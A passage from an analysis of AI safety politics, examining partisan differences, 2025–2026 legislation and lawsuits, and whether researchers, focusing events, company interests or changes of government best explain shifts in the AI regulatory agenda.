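Opponents can exploit these differences. The White House's March framework asks Congress to protect children and hold down electricity costs, which would satisfy some of the coalition without restricting frontier development. Owen Daniels of CSET told the Associated Press that Democrats might benefit from finding common ground with it, but would struggle to convince voters that the result addressed all their concerns.

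Voters differ moderately by party. In the September 2026 poll, majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, but the share was 22 points higher among Democrats. But in a June 2025 Pew survey, about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and in earlier Pew surveys Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. The questions differ, so these figures can't show that a partisan gap opened in 2026. Pew also found in 2025 that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, so some of the disagreement may be about who is in charge.

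Among officials, the partisan split depends on the institution. Democratic governors signed the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The lawsuits come from both parties, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat. Republicans in Congress helped write the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and Hawley's licensing bill, but a Republican president called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax. The Senate's 99–1 vote to protect state AI laws shows that a bipartisan majority can form, though catastrophe was not the senators' main concern. The issue is becoming partisan in the presidency but has not yet divided Congress along party lines.

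### What moved the agenda

Researchers' advocacy can't explain when governments began paying attention. Bostrom's argument was nine years old in 2023, and Good's was 58. In 2025 the advocates had more money, staff and official contacts than two years earlier, yet they lost influence in Washington. Their effect is easier to see in what governments then did. Biden's order, for example, set a compute threshold and addressed self-replication, and both ideas came from people who had worked on the problem for years. Without them, ChatGPT would probably still have led to new rules, but mostly about jobs, bias and copyright.

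Focusing events explain the timing better. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out just before the hearings and summits of 2023, and the Hugging Face attack came before the rush of 2026. But some House members were already talking about humanity's destruction in April 2026, and most of Congress waited until Coxon resigned, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. This fits the finding that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change unless experience of the problem has accumulated.

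The reversal of 2025 was not a response to an event that discredited the warnings. The most dramatic event that January was the success of a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which many people in Washington took as a reason to go faster. But Trump had revoked Biden's order a week before the model caused technology shares to crash, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the previous September.

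Company interests explain the reversal well, since OpenAI and others had turned against strict rules once legislators might pass them. They explain the events of 2026 less well. A common limit on the pace of development might protect the leading companies from competitors, but that motive does not explain why OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to sell. Companies also have different interests. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the developers, called their fears a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. If companies controlled the agenda, they would not have lost the Senate vote on state laws.

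Changes in who governed explain the American reversal better than any of these. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were still there in January 2025, but the politics had changed. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, and the Associated Press reports that he sees AI as driving the stock market. Elections can't be the whole explanation, because Europe moved in the same direction without a leader like Trump. Britain's Labour Party won power in 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but its government had not introduced a bill by the time of the Paris summit, when the European Commission dropped its AI liability proposal. American pressure and fear of losing investment or falling behind the United States probably influenced both.

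Even in the United States, the reversal was mainly federal. Advocates who had lost the White House's support took their proposals to California and New York, where the president cannot veto bills.
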